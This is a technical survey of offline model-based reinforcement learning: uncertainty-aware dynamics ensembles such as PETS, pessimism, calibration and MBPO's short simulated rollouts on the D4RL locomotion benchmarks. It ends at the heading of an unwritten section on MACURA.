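# Uncertainty-Aware Dynamics Models and Pessimism in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

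## Background on learning a policy inside a learned simulator

Offline model-based reinforcement learning trains an agent using only a record of past behaviour. It first fits a simulator to the record, then trains a decision rule inside the simulator. The approach grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and it uses the same vocabulary.

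### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a description of a world in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

M = (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, d₀ the distribution of starting states, r(s, a) the reward, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a walking robot, the state might consist of joint angles and speeds, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward mostly forward speed.

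A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s)

The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The Q-value is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

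Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The Bellman update moves a Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the step that follows:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′), where the policy supplies a′ in state s′

The right-hand side, known as the target, also contains an estimate. Updating one estimate towards another is called value bootstrapping. Repeating the update leads to the true values when a table can hold every Q-value and the target averages over all possible next steps, but this is not guaranteed when a neural network represents the Q-values.

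An actor-critic algorithm alternates between training two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that serves as the policy. To update the critic, the algorithm takes a batch of stored transitions (s, a, r, s′), samples an action a′ from the current policy at each s′, computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′), and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. To update the actor, it samples actions from the policy at stored states and makes those with higher Q-values more probable. Because this changes the policy, the critic must then be updated again. In the online version, the agent also collects new transitions with its latest policy between rounds of updates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm of this type.

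### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent collects no new transitions during training. The algorithm must learn the best policy it can from a fixed dataset collected by a behaviour policy or a mixture of policies.

Learning from recorded data is most appealing where trial and error is dangerous or slow. In medicine, an example from Levine and colleagues, no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already hold long records of what doctors did and what followed. A self-driving car that explores badly can kill someone. A robot can usually practise safely, but practising every skill in every home would take far too long, and data from old skills may be reusable for new ones. In each case the aim is to do better than the people or programs that produced the data, which is possible even if none of the recorded runs is excellent.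 If one recorded path leads from A to B and another from B to C, an algorithm can join them into a route from A to C. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls this stitching.

An actor-critic algorithm can run offline without modification if its replay buffer is filled with the dataset and never added to, but this often fails badly because of how the critic's target is computed. The state s′ comes from the data, but the action a′ comes from the policy being trained, and the dataset may contain nothing like it. The critic's value for that action is then an extrapolation. Since the policy improves by moving towards actions with high Q-values, it moves towards actions whose values are overestimated, and the next round of targets includes the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, attribute the failure to choosing actions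 by their estimated value without considering how accurate the estimate is. An online agent would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and lower the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action, so the estimate stays too high.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the accumulation down. If ζₖ is the total error in a Q-value after round k and δₖ the new error from that round's fitting, then

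ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. Old errors come back almost undiminished. With γ = 0.99, a constant fitting error δ can build up to 100δ. Kumar and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic on a fixed set of expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. The policy's real returns were negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and adding data did not fix it. Ordinary overfitting would have eased with more data. Nor can one blame bad examples, as the data came from an expert.

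However, ordinary methods can work well on some datasets. If the behaviour policy picked actions uniformly at random, no action lies outside the data, and Levine and colleagues note that a plain actor-critic algorithm can then do very well. They also cite a robot grasping system that learned useful strategies by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robots improved it considerably. Much depends on data coverage, meaning how many of the states and actions a good policy would visit appear in the dataset.

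This problem is called distribution shift, meaning that the learned policy reaches states and actions that differ from those in the data. During training, the shift in actions corrupts the targets. Once the policy runs in the world, the states shift too. Levine and colleagues illustrate the second effect with an imitation learner that is given the optimal action at every recorded state and errs with probability ε on similar states. Over a run of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take the learner to unfamiliar states, where its error rate may be higher, and it may never return to familiar ones. If it could instead collect labels on the states it visits itself, the bound would grow as Hε. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this would reduce the bound from a mistake at every step to about one mistake in the whole run.

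### Fitting a simulator and acting in it

A model-based method first fits a dynamics model to the dataset by supervised learning, to predict the recorded next state, and usually the reward, from a state and an action. It then uses the model in place of the real environment, either to plan or to train a policy. A planner simulates many action sequences from the current state, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again at the next step. Policy training, often with an actor-critic algorithm, uses simulated rollouts mixed with the recorded transitions.

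Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *MOPO* that learning a policy inside a learned model suits offline data, because the model can learn from every transition, even one without reward, and supervised learning gives steadier training signals than value bootstrapping. They also want the policy to be able to move beyond the data. Many earlier offline methods kept the policy close to the behaviour policy, which limits both the damage from bad extrapolation and the possible improvement. A model that generalises slightly beyond its data could support better behaviour than any in the dataset. It is less clear whether a model helps even in theory. Levine and colleagues point out that value learning also uses the dataset as a kind of model, and that the two approaches produce identical updates with linear function approximation. They leave the question open for neural networks.

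Online methods have long used the same two steps, but model errors do much less harm there. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot will land a certain leap, the policy learns to leap, the robot falls, and the fall enters the dataset, so the next version of the model predicts it. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) observes that offline learning allows no exploration through which the model could correct itself, so a policy drawn to a model error stays drawn to it until deployment.

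### Model exploitation

A policy exploits its model when its predicted return is high because of the model's errors. Searching for the policy with the highest predicted return can cause this even when the model is unbiased.

Suppose an agent has 100 actions, each with a true value of 10, and a model's prediction of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5. So the agent expects about 12.5 on average and gets 10. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 actions and about 3.2 with 1,000.

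van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, plotted this bias for Q-learning under the same assumptions and proved that it does not depend on independence. If m actions are equally good, and the errors sum to zero with an average square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For 100 actions and C = 1 that guaranteed minimum is only 0.1; the typical figure is far larger. Decision theorists know the effect as the optimizer's curse, and it remains a live problem in value learning: *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reduces it by training two Q-functions, each of which helps to form the other's targets. Such cures rely on the second estimate having different errors from the first. Two models that share a dataset also share its gaps.

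Overestimation does harm when it is uneven across actions, since overestimating every value by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Offline datasets make the errors very uneven. Suppose 90 actions are well recorded, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 are barely recorded, with a standard deviation of 1. Even if each of the 10 is one unit worse than the rest, one of them will look best about two times in three. A policy trained in a simulator faces this choice at every step of every rollout, and the model's errors compound because it takes its own predictions as input. Training therefore has an enormous number of chances to find an error that makes a bad action look good.

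### Two kinds of uncertainty, and pessimism

Most work in this literature addresses the problem by estimating where the model had too little data to predict reliably. This requires separating two sources of spread in the model's predictions.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that more data would not remove. A commuter who has taken the same bus for years still knows only that it will come between two minutes early and six minutes late, depending on traffic. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. On her first day in a new town, the commuter does not know whether the bus runs every ten minutes or every hour, and a week of commuting would clear up most of it. The offline problem is chiefly epistemic. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement within a probabilistic ensemble, a set of separately trained networks that each predict a distribution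 over the next state.

Pessimism means deliberately valuing poorly known actions or states below their best estimate, so that the policy has less to gain from the model's errors. In the example of the 100 actions, subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate lowers the chance that one of the 10 inferior actions looks best from about two in three to about one in a hundred. But if those 10 had been a full unit better than the rest, the same subtraction would have made one of the other actions look best about one time in five.

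Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, give the general form. Many models agree with the data where there is data and differ elsewhere. A pessimistic method looks for the policy whose return is highest under the worst, or nearly the worst, of them:

maximise over π the minimum over m of J(π, m)

where J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π in model m. The formula leaves open which models belong in the set, just as the example took the standard deviations as known. In practice both have to come from the same limited data as the model. Levine and colleagues think this asks more of an uncertainty estimate than exploration does. An exploring agent can be wrong about many promising actions so long as the good ones are among those it tries. An offline agent needs the estimate to say how far each prediction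 can be trusted. Too wide an estimate stops it learning, and too narrow a one lets exploitation back in.

### The D4RL locomotion datasets

Researchers usually test these methods on D4RL, a collection of datasets and tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies: halfcheetah, a two-legged runner; hopper, a single leg; and walker2d, a pair of legs with a torso. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as running as fast as possible without falling, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The physics engine MuJoCo simulates the bodies and stands in for the real world. The dynamics model learns to imitate MuJoCo from the dataset alone, and the learned policy runs in MuJoCo only in the final test.

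Each body comes with several datasets, of which four matter most here. The sizes are those of the original release.

| Dataset | Where the data come from | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | A randomly initialised policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium | A soft actor-critic policy whose training stopped early, at about a third of expert performance | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | Everything the agent experienced in training up to the medium level | 101,000 (halfcheetah), 200,920 (hopper), 100,930 (walker2d) |
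| medium-expert | Equal parts medium and expert data | 2,000,000 |

The datasets differ in coverage as well as quality. The medium datasets come from one policy and cover a narrow range of behaviour. The medium-replay datasets are smaller but more varied because they include the agent's early failures.

Raw returns differ greatly between the bodies, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

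normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches the return of a random policy, and a score of 100 matches that of a fully trained soft actor-critic agent. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists these two returns as −280 and 12,135 for halfcheetah, −20 and 3,234 for hopper, and 2 and 4,592 for walker2d. A hopper policy with a return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores above 100 are possible because a policy can outperform the soft actor-critic agent.

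The score measures how well a policy runs in MuJoCo, not how well the dynamics model predicted it would run. A policy can score 60 when its model predicted 65 or 600, and only a separate comparison would reveal the overconfidence. Another weakness is that researchers often choose an algorithm's settings by running candidate policies in MuJoCo, which someone with only hospital records could not do. Fu and colleagues warned that this practice leads to over-optimistic expectations, and they set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final evaluation. They also acknowledged that their benchmark does not explore randomness in the environment in depth. MuJoCo's bodies move deterministically, which leaves little aleatoric uncertainty for a model to learn, so a method that treats noise as uncertainty from limited data loses little performance on these tasks.

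## PETS, an ensemble that separates noise from ignorance

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) is an online method, but many offline methods later borrowed its dynamics model. Before PETS, researchers who wanted uncertainty estimates often used Gaussian processes, which interpolate smoothly between recorded examples and predict a wider spread further from them. Gaussian processes learned simple control tasks from very little data. However, the computation they need grows with the cube of the number of examples, as Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their usual smoothness assumption fits poorly with abrupt contacts, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. Neural networks can handle large datasets and abrupt contacts, but most earlier work used deterministic networks, which overfitted the small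 datasets available early in training. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, using neural networks that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### A network that outputs a Gaussian

Each network in PETS takes a state and an action and outputs two numbers for every component of the next state: a mean μ and a variance σ². Together they define a Gaussian distribution. If the recorded value of that component is y, the loss is

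loss = (μ − y)² / σ² + log σ²

Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the Gaussian assigns to y, so a lower loss means the network assigned a higher density to the observed outcome. The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so an error adds less to the loss where the predicted variance is large. With this term alone, the network could push the loss toward zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. The second term discourages this because it grows with the predicted variance.

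Suppose the predicted mean is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The loss is 4 − 4.6 = −0.6 if the network is overconfident and predicts σ² = 0.01, and 0.04 if it is very underconfident and predicts σ² = 1. The loss is lowest, about −2.2, when σ² equals the squared error, 0.04. Over many similar transitions, the best variance is the average squared error, so the network learns how noisy each region is without noise labels.

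An older method was to train several networks on squared error alone and use the spread of their predictions to estimate uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) compared this method with a single network that learned to predict the variance as well, using 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. The learned variance gave better uncertainty estimates. Combining five such networks improved the estimates further, especially far from the points.

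### Five members and two variances

A single network of this kind captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Chua and colleagues train five networks to capture epistemic uncertainty as well. Each starts from different random weights and learns from its own resampled dataset, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N recorded ones. A resampled dataset contains about 63% of the distinct transitions on average. The five networks learn similar predictions where data are plentiful, but they can disagree where data are scarce because little constrains them there.

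The resampling may be unnecessary. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse, since each network saw less data, and that random starting weights and a random order of examples produced enough variety. To test the ensembles on unfamiliar inputs, they trained them on images of handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Larger ensembles were less certain about the letters, while a rival method that randomly switches off parts of one network remained highly confident about some of them.

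To get one prediction from B members, PETS treats them as an equal mixture of Gaussians. The mean of the mixture is the average of the members' means:

μ* = (1/B) Σ μ_b

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For member b, the average square is σ_b² + μ_b², so the variance of the mixture is

(1/B) Σ (σ_b² + μ_b²) − μ*²

Regrouping the terms gives

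total variance = (1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ*)²

The first part is the average of the members' own variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means, or ensemble disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. This identity is called the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied the same split to networks with a probability distribution over their weights.

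Take five members that each predict a variance of 0.04:

| | Members' means | Mean of the mixture | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Far from the data | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.04 |

The average prediction is 1.0 in both rows, so a planner that used only the average could not distinguish them. Neither could a planner that used only the members' own variances.

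### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

These formulas cover one step, but a planner may look 30 steps ahead. PETS carries the uncertainty forward with particles, which are simulated copies of the current state. For each candidate sequence of actions, it creates 20 particles, assigns each to a member of the ensemble, draws the particle's next state from that member's Gaussian, and repeats the draw until the end of the horizon. Chua and colleagues call this trajectory sampling. In the TS1 variant, each particle gets a new randomly chosen member at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same member throughout.

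Disagreement between members can add much more variance over several steps under TS∞ than under TS1. Suppose the five members in the first row of the table predict how far the state moves in one step, and each member's prediction is the same in every state. Over ten steps, the noise contributes a variance of 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in either variant. Under TS∞, a member that predicts slightly too much movement does so at all ten steps, so the members' average positions end up ten times as far apart as after one step, and the epistemic variance is 100 × 0.02 = 2. Under TS1, high and low predictions partly cancel along each path, so disagreement contributes only 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

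TS∞ also keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separable. If the final particles are grouped by ensemble member, the average variance within groups estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the group means estimates epistemic uncertainty. With 20 particles and five members, each mean is based on only four particles, so some noise contaminates the epistemic estimate. TS1 particles cannot be grouped this way because each path mixes several members. TS1 in effect treats uncertainty about the dynamics as if the dynamics were redrawn at every step, when they are actually fixed but unknown. Like TS∞, the 2026 offline method of Ni and colleagues keeps one member for a whole rollout.

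To choose an action, PETS searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws a few hundred action sequences from a Gaussian, scores each one, moves the Gaussian towards the best-scoring sequences, and repeats this a few times. The score is the reward averaged over the P particles and summed over the horizon:

score = Σₜ (1/P) Σₚ r(sₜᵖ, aₜ)

The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then replans, so PETS needs no policy network or Q-values. After each trial, PETS adds the new transitions to its dataset and retrains the ensemble.

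### Benchmark results and ablations

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four MuJoCo tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing an object with the arm, and running as a half-cheetah. On all four, it matched the final performance of proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that learns without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials. On half-cheetah, it needed about an eighth as many samples as soft actor-critic and 1/125 as many as proximal policy optimisation. This was notable in 2018 because model-based methods had tended to learn quickly and then level off at a lower score. However, the learning curves show the best reward so far in each run, so they would hide a later collapse. Researchers have since used PETS to test other ensembles. In *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025), the standard PETS ensemble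 scored 5,394 ± 1,441 on half-cheetah.

The ablations compared four kinds of model, listed here from best to worst:

| Model | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | Yes | Yes |
| One probabilistic network | Yes | No |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes |
| One deterministic network | No | No |

The order was broadly the same across tasks, though the full ensemble was not the best on the cart-pole task. The middle rows are surprising because MuJoCo's dynamics contain no noise for a variance output to learn. One possible reason is that the loss lets a probabilistic network give less weight to transitions it can't fit, such as hard contacts, and fit the rest more closely.

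Chua and colleagues also varied how the planner propagated uncertainty. Besides trajectory sampling, they tried propagating only the average prediction and fitting a single Gaussian to the particles at every step. The choice made little difference overall, although the single Gaussian did badly on half-cheetah. They concluded that using uncertainty in training mattered a good deal and that refining how it was propagated brought only minor gains. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that probabilistic ensembles make better models, but weak evidence that planning improves when it accounts for where the model is unreliable.

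Propagating uncertainty helped more when Chua and colleagues added random noise to the cart's actions. The planner then generally needed both a probabilistic ensemble and propagated uncertainty to perform consistently. Propagation also made performance less sensitive to the choice of horizon. If the horizon is too long, the particles for every candidate action sequence spread widely, so later actions have little effect on the average reward and the early actions mostly determine the score. A deterministic model still makes precise predictions at long range, and the planner acts on them.

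### Variance far from the data

The loss constrains the predicted variance only at recorded states and actions. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and the variance need not be large. Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity, and either can ruin a plan.

Their remedy was to bound the output by the lowest and highest variances the network had predicted on its training data. If these have logarithms m and M, the network's raw output v passes through two steps:

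v ← M − softplus(M − v)

v ← m + softplus(v − m)

where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. With M = −2, a raw output of 50 becomes almost exactly −2, while an output of −5 becomes −5.05 and so barely changes. The second step does the same at the lower end.

Bounding the predicted variance prevents absurd values but does not make the variance informative outside the training data, where it can still fall anywhere between the lowest and highest noise levels in the training set. Disagreement between ensemble members is therefore the only sign that a prediction there is unreliable. But five networks with the same architecture and nearly the same data can agree on a wrong answer, so researchers have to measure how closely disagreement tracks error.

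### A planner that averages over risk

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not make PETS cautious, because the planner maximises expected reward. Suppose there are 20 particles, four per ensemble member, and all of them earn a reward of 10 for one action sequence. For another sequence, four of the five members predict a reward of 15 and the fifth predicts a fall and a reward of −5. The second sequence averages (16 × 15 − 4 × 5) / 20 = 11, so PETS chooses it. Averaging does give some accidental protection when the reward depends on holding a precise pose, because widely scattered particles mostly miss the pose and lower the average. But when the reward is for speed, a few particles with very high predicted speeds can raise the average.

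Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, criticise PETS on this ground. They built a maze in which the shortest route to the goal crosses a bridge swept by random gusts. A PETS-style planner reached the goal in 58% of runs. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty raised this to as much as 96%, but the agent hardly moved when the penalty was too large. The model had seen plenty of data from the whole maze, so the experiment tests how well the planner avoids noise and gives little evidence about how it handles ignorance. They also gave epistemic uncertainty a bonus, to draw the agent towards unexplored places, whereas an offline agent needs a penalty on it because it cannot explore.

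Depeweg and colleagues had already tried that sign on a fixed batch of data. Their argument starts from the gap between the cost a policy incurs in the model and its cost in reality. If the true dynamics are themselves a random draw from the learned distribution over models, then at each step

expected squared gap = variance, across models, of the expected cost

The right-hand side is the epistemic part of the variance decomposition, applied to cost. Penalising it should steer the policy to where the model is reliable. On a simulated industrial plant, a policy was trained without any penalty, and its real costs diverged from the predicted costs after about 20 steps. Adding an epistemic penalty kept the two close and lowered the real cost. Heavier penalties narrowed the gap further but raised the cost. The derivation assumes that the truth lies within the spread of the models' predictions,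 which is doubtful where the models all extrapolate in the same way.

Radic Webster and Flach (2021) added a similar penalty to the PETS planner in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*. They trained the ensemble on a fixed cart-and-pole dataset, with every transition removed in which the pole leaned more than six degrees to one side. The planner used TS∞ and subtracted a multiple of the particles' variance from the predicted reward. It spent less time than plain PETS in the region missing from the data, but it also earned less reward. This is close to offline pessimism, though on a very small problem. They acknowledge that their measure does not fully separate the two uncertainties, since the variance across all particles includes noise as well as disagreement between the models.

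### CARL, a cautious variant

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) uses PETS in a larger test of caution. Its method, CARL, trains one ensemble across many practice environments where failure does not matter, such as driving simulations with cars of different widths. The agent then moves to an unfamiliar environment where a crash ends the episode, such as one with a car twice as wide as any it has driven. The agent doesn't know which car it has, and the spread of the particles should reflect that uncertainty. CARL keeps training the model on data from the new environment.

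CARL comes in two versions. One scores each action sequence by the average of the worst half of its particles. In the earlier example, the worst ten particles of the risky sequence average (6 × 15 − 4 × 5) / 10 = 7, so CARL chooses the safe sequence, which scores 10. The other version also trains the ensemble to predict catastrophes, using labels supplied in the practice environments. At each simulated step, it counts the members that predict a probability of catastrophe above a threshold, usually 0.5, and subtracts a very large penalty for each.

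On half-cheetah with a disabled front foot, the catastrophe version reached a reward of about 1,400 after ten episodes, compared with nearly 1,200 for ordinary PETS with the same practice and further training. The worst-half version reached only 750. In the driving task with the widest car, only the catastrophe version completed the turn, by going slowly and swinging wide. Zhang and colleagues also tried both ideas on a robot hand that rotates two balls, using a different model-based method because PETS could not learn the task. The worst-half version dropped the balls more often than the ordinary planner.

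Most of CARL's advantage therefore came from being told which states were catastrophic. Pessimism about reward alone helped on cart-pole but hurt performance on half-cheetah and the robot hand. More caution did not always make the agent safer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the catastrophe threshold to 0.25, the car often did not turn at all, and sometimes it then hit road boundaries that it had never encountered in training.

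### Calibration

Penalties and worst-case scores all depend on the size of the predicted spread. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that neural networks, including ensembles, often get this size wrong. They argue that a model should be calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% probability should happen about 80% of the time. For a continuous quantity, the outcome should fall below the model's predicted 90th percentile in 90% of cases, and likewise for every other percentile.

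A good model's predictions must be sharp as well as calibrated, meaning as narrow as the evidence allows. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters more than sharpness for planning, because a planner averages reward over the predicted distribution, and a wrong distribution gives wrong averages.

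Their remedy corrects the model's probabilities after training, without changing the model itself. They set aside part of the data and check, for each predicted percentile, how often the outcome fell below it. A small correction function then learns to map each predicted probability to the observed frequency, for example 0.90 to 0.75 if only 75% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90th percentile. They added this step to a version of PETS, with a separate correction for each component of the state, and refitted it after every trial. On half-cheetah, the corrected version came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the uncorrected version needed.

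In a second experiment, Malik and colleagues used a different kind of neural network to forecast demand for the 100 best-selling products of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, and a planner to order perishable stock. Without correction for miscalibration, the planner ordered too little, leaving customers 17,358 units short while 3,148 units spoiled. With correction, the shortfall fell to 9,327 units and spoilage rose to 7,466, so the total loss dropped 18%, from 20,506 units to 16,793. Better calibration made the planner order more here, so the correction is not a form of pessimism.

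Malik and colleagues also prove that, in problems with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives a policy the same average value as the real environment. The proof requires the model to be calibrated on the states and actions that the policy visits. PETS can roughly meet this condition because its planner collects new data in every trial, and some of that data can be added to the calibration set. An offline algorithm can only set aside data from the behaviour policy for calibration. Recalibration then corrects the model's confidence on familiar transitions but may leave it badly wrong on the unfamiliar ones that a new policy visits.

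## MBPO and short simulated rollouts

A model with small one-step errors can still produce an inaccurate rollout because of compounding error. Every simulated step after the first starts from a predicted state instead of a real one, so the earlier error carries over, the dynamics may enlarge it, and the model adds a new one.

Suppose a model is off by 0.01 at every step, always in the same direction, and the dynamics stretch any difference between two states by a factor of 1.2 per step, as when a body has started to topple. The error after n steps is then

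eₙ = 1.2 × eₙ₋₁ + 0.01

This gives errors of 0.01, 0.022, 0.036, 0.054 and 0.074 over the first five steps, and about 1.9 after 20. Most of the error after 20 steps comes from the stretching. Without it, the error would be only 0.2, and if the dynamics shrank differences by a factor of 0.8 per step, the error would never exceed 0.05. How far a model can safely simulate therefore depends on its accuracy and on how much the dynamics stretch or shrink errors in the states the rollout visits.

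The benchmark tasks last up to 1,000 steps, far longer than most learned models can simulate. Some earlier methods simulated whole episodes from the starting state, and researchers tested them on shortened versions of the tasks. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which instead starts many short rollouts, called branched rollouts, from states the agent has visited in the real environment. MBPO is an online method, but a lot of later work builds on its training loop.

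### How MBPO works

MBPO repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores the transitions in a buffer of real data.
2. MBPO refits an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks to that buffer. The networks predict the reward as well as the next state.
3. It picks real states at random from the buffer and simulates k steps from each with the current policy. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble makes each prediction, as in the TS1 variant of PETS.
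4. The simulated transitions go into a second buffer.
5. Soft actor-critic (SAC) updates its critic and policy on this data.

For every real step, MBPO generates 400 rollouts and makes up to 40 policy updates, far more than SAC can usually make without becoming unstable. Most of the training data is simulated. The reimplementation in *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) uses batches with 95% simulated data by default.

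MBPO uses its ensemble only to vary the simulated transitions. Because these come from different members, the policy can't rely on the errors of any single network, and the critic learns roughly the average of their predictions. Like the PETS planner, MBPO doesn't penalize disagreement between members.

### The return bound

Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far the return in simulation can exceed the real one. It depends on two errors, both expressed as total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

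- ε_m is the model's expected one-step error on data from the policy that collected it.
- ε_π is the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the data-collecting policy.

If η[π] is the real return of policy π, η_branch[π] its return under branched rollouts of k steps, and r_max the largest possible reward, then

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max × [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π / (1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)]

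The first term arises because the rollouts start from states that the old policy reached, which the new policy might not visit. It shrinks as k grows, since the new policy then controls more of the path. The second term covers differences between the two policies' actions, and part of it shrinks with k as well. The third is the model error that builds up over the k simulated steps. It includes 2ε_π because ε_m describes the old policy's data, and the proof allows for larger model error as the new policy moves away from that data.

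Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the sum of the first two terms by γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) and raises the third by (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ). Since γᵏ is never more than 1, the increase is always larger than the decrease. The penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, when the model is not used.

Janner and colleagues suspected that the proof was too pessimistic about how badly a model generalises. To check, they trained models on data from one policy, continued to improve the policy, and measured the models' errors on the states that the later policies reached. The error rose as the policies moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more data. They then replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, an estimate of the model's error under the current policy, and derived a new bound:

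η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max × [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m′ / (1 − γ)]

Adding a step to a k-step rollout now reduces the penalty as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 11 steps if ε_m′ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If ε_m′ is 0.1 or more, the best length is again zero.

The bound is too loose for these lengths to be taken literally. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but the penalty in the 69-step case is about 1,690. The bound gives a reason to use a model for a limited number of steps, but no useful guarantee about the return. It is also harder to apply offline. Janner and colleagues could measure generalisation by running the later policies in the real environment, which an offline agent can't do.

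### Rollout length in the 2019 experiments

On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience on hopper and 40 minutes on walker2d. Its final performance was close to that of the best model-free methods, whereas PETS had trouble with larger bodies such as Ant. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual when it made a similarly high number of updates without simulated data, so the extra updates alone do not explain MBPO's faster learning.

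The best schedule on hopper raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues used single-step rollouts throughout training on three of the six tasks, including halfcheetah and walker2d. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna later used only single-step rollouts in *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020). They chose the rollouts to make the simulated data more diverse, and matched MBPO with a quarter of the policy updates.

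Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. They ran a trained hopper policy in both the model and the real environment and found the two returns highly correlated. Across the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. These results are encouraging, but MBPO kept correcting the model with new data during training, so they may not carry over to a fixed dataset.

### MACURA, stopping where the members disagree

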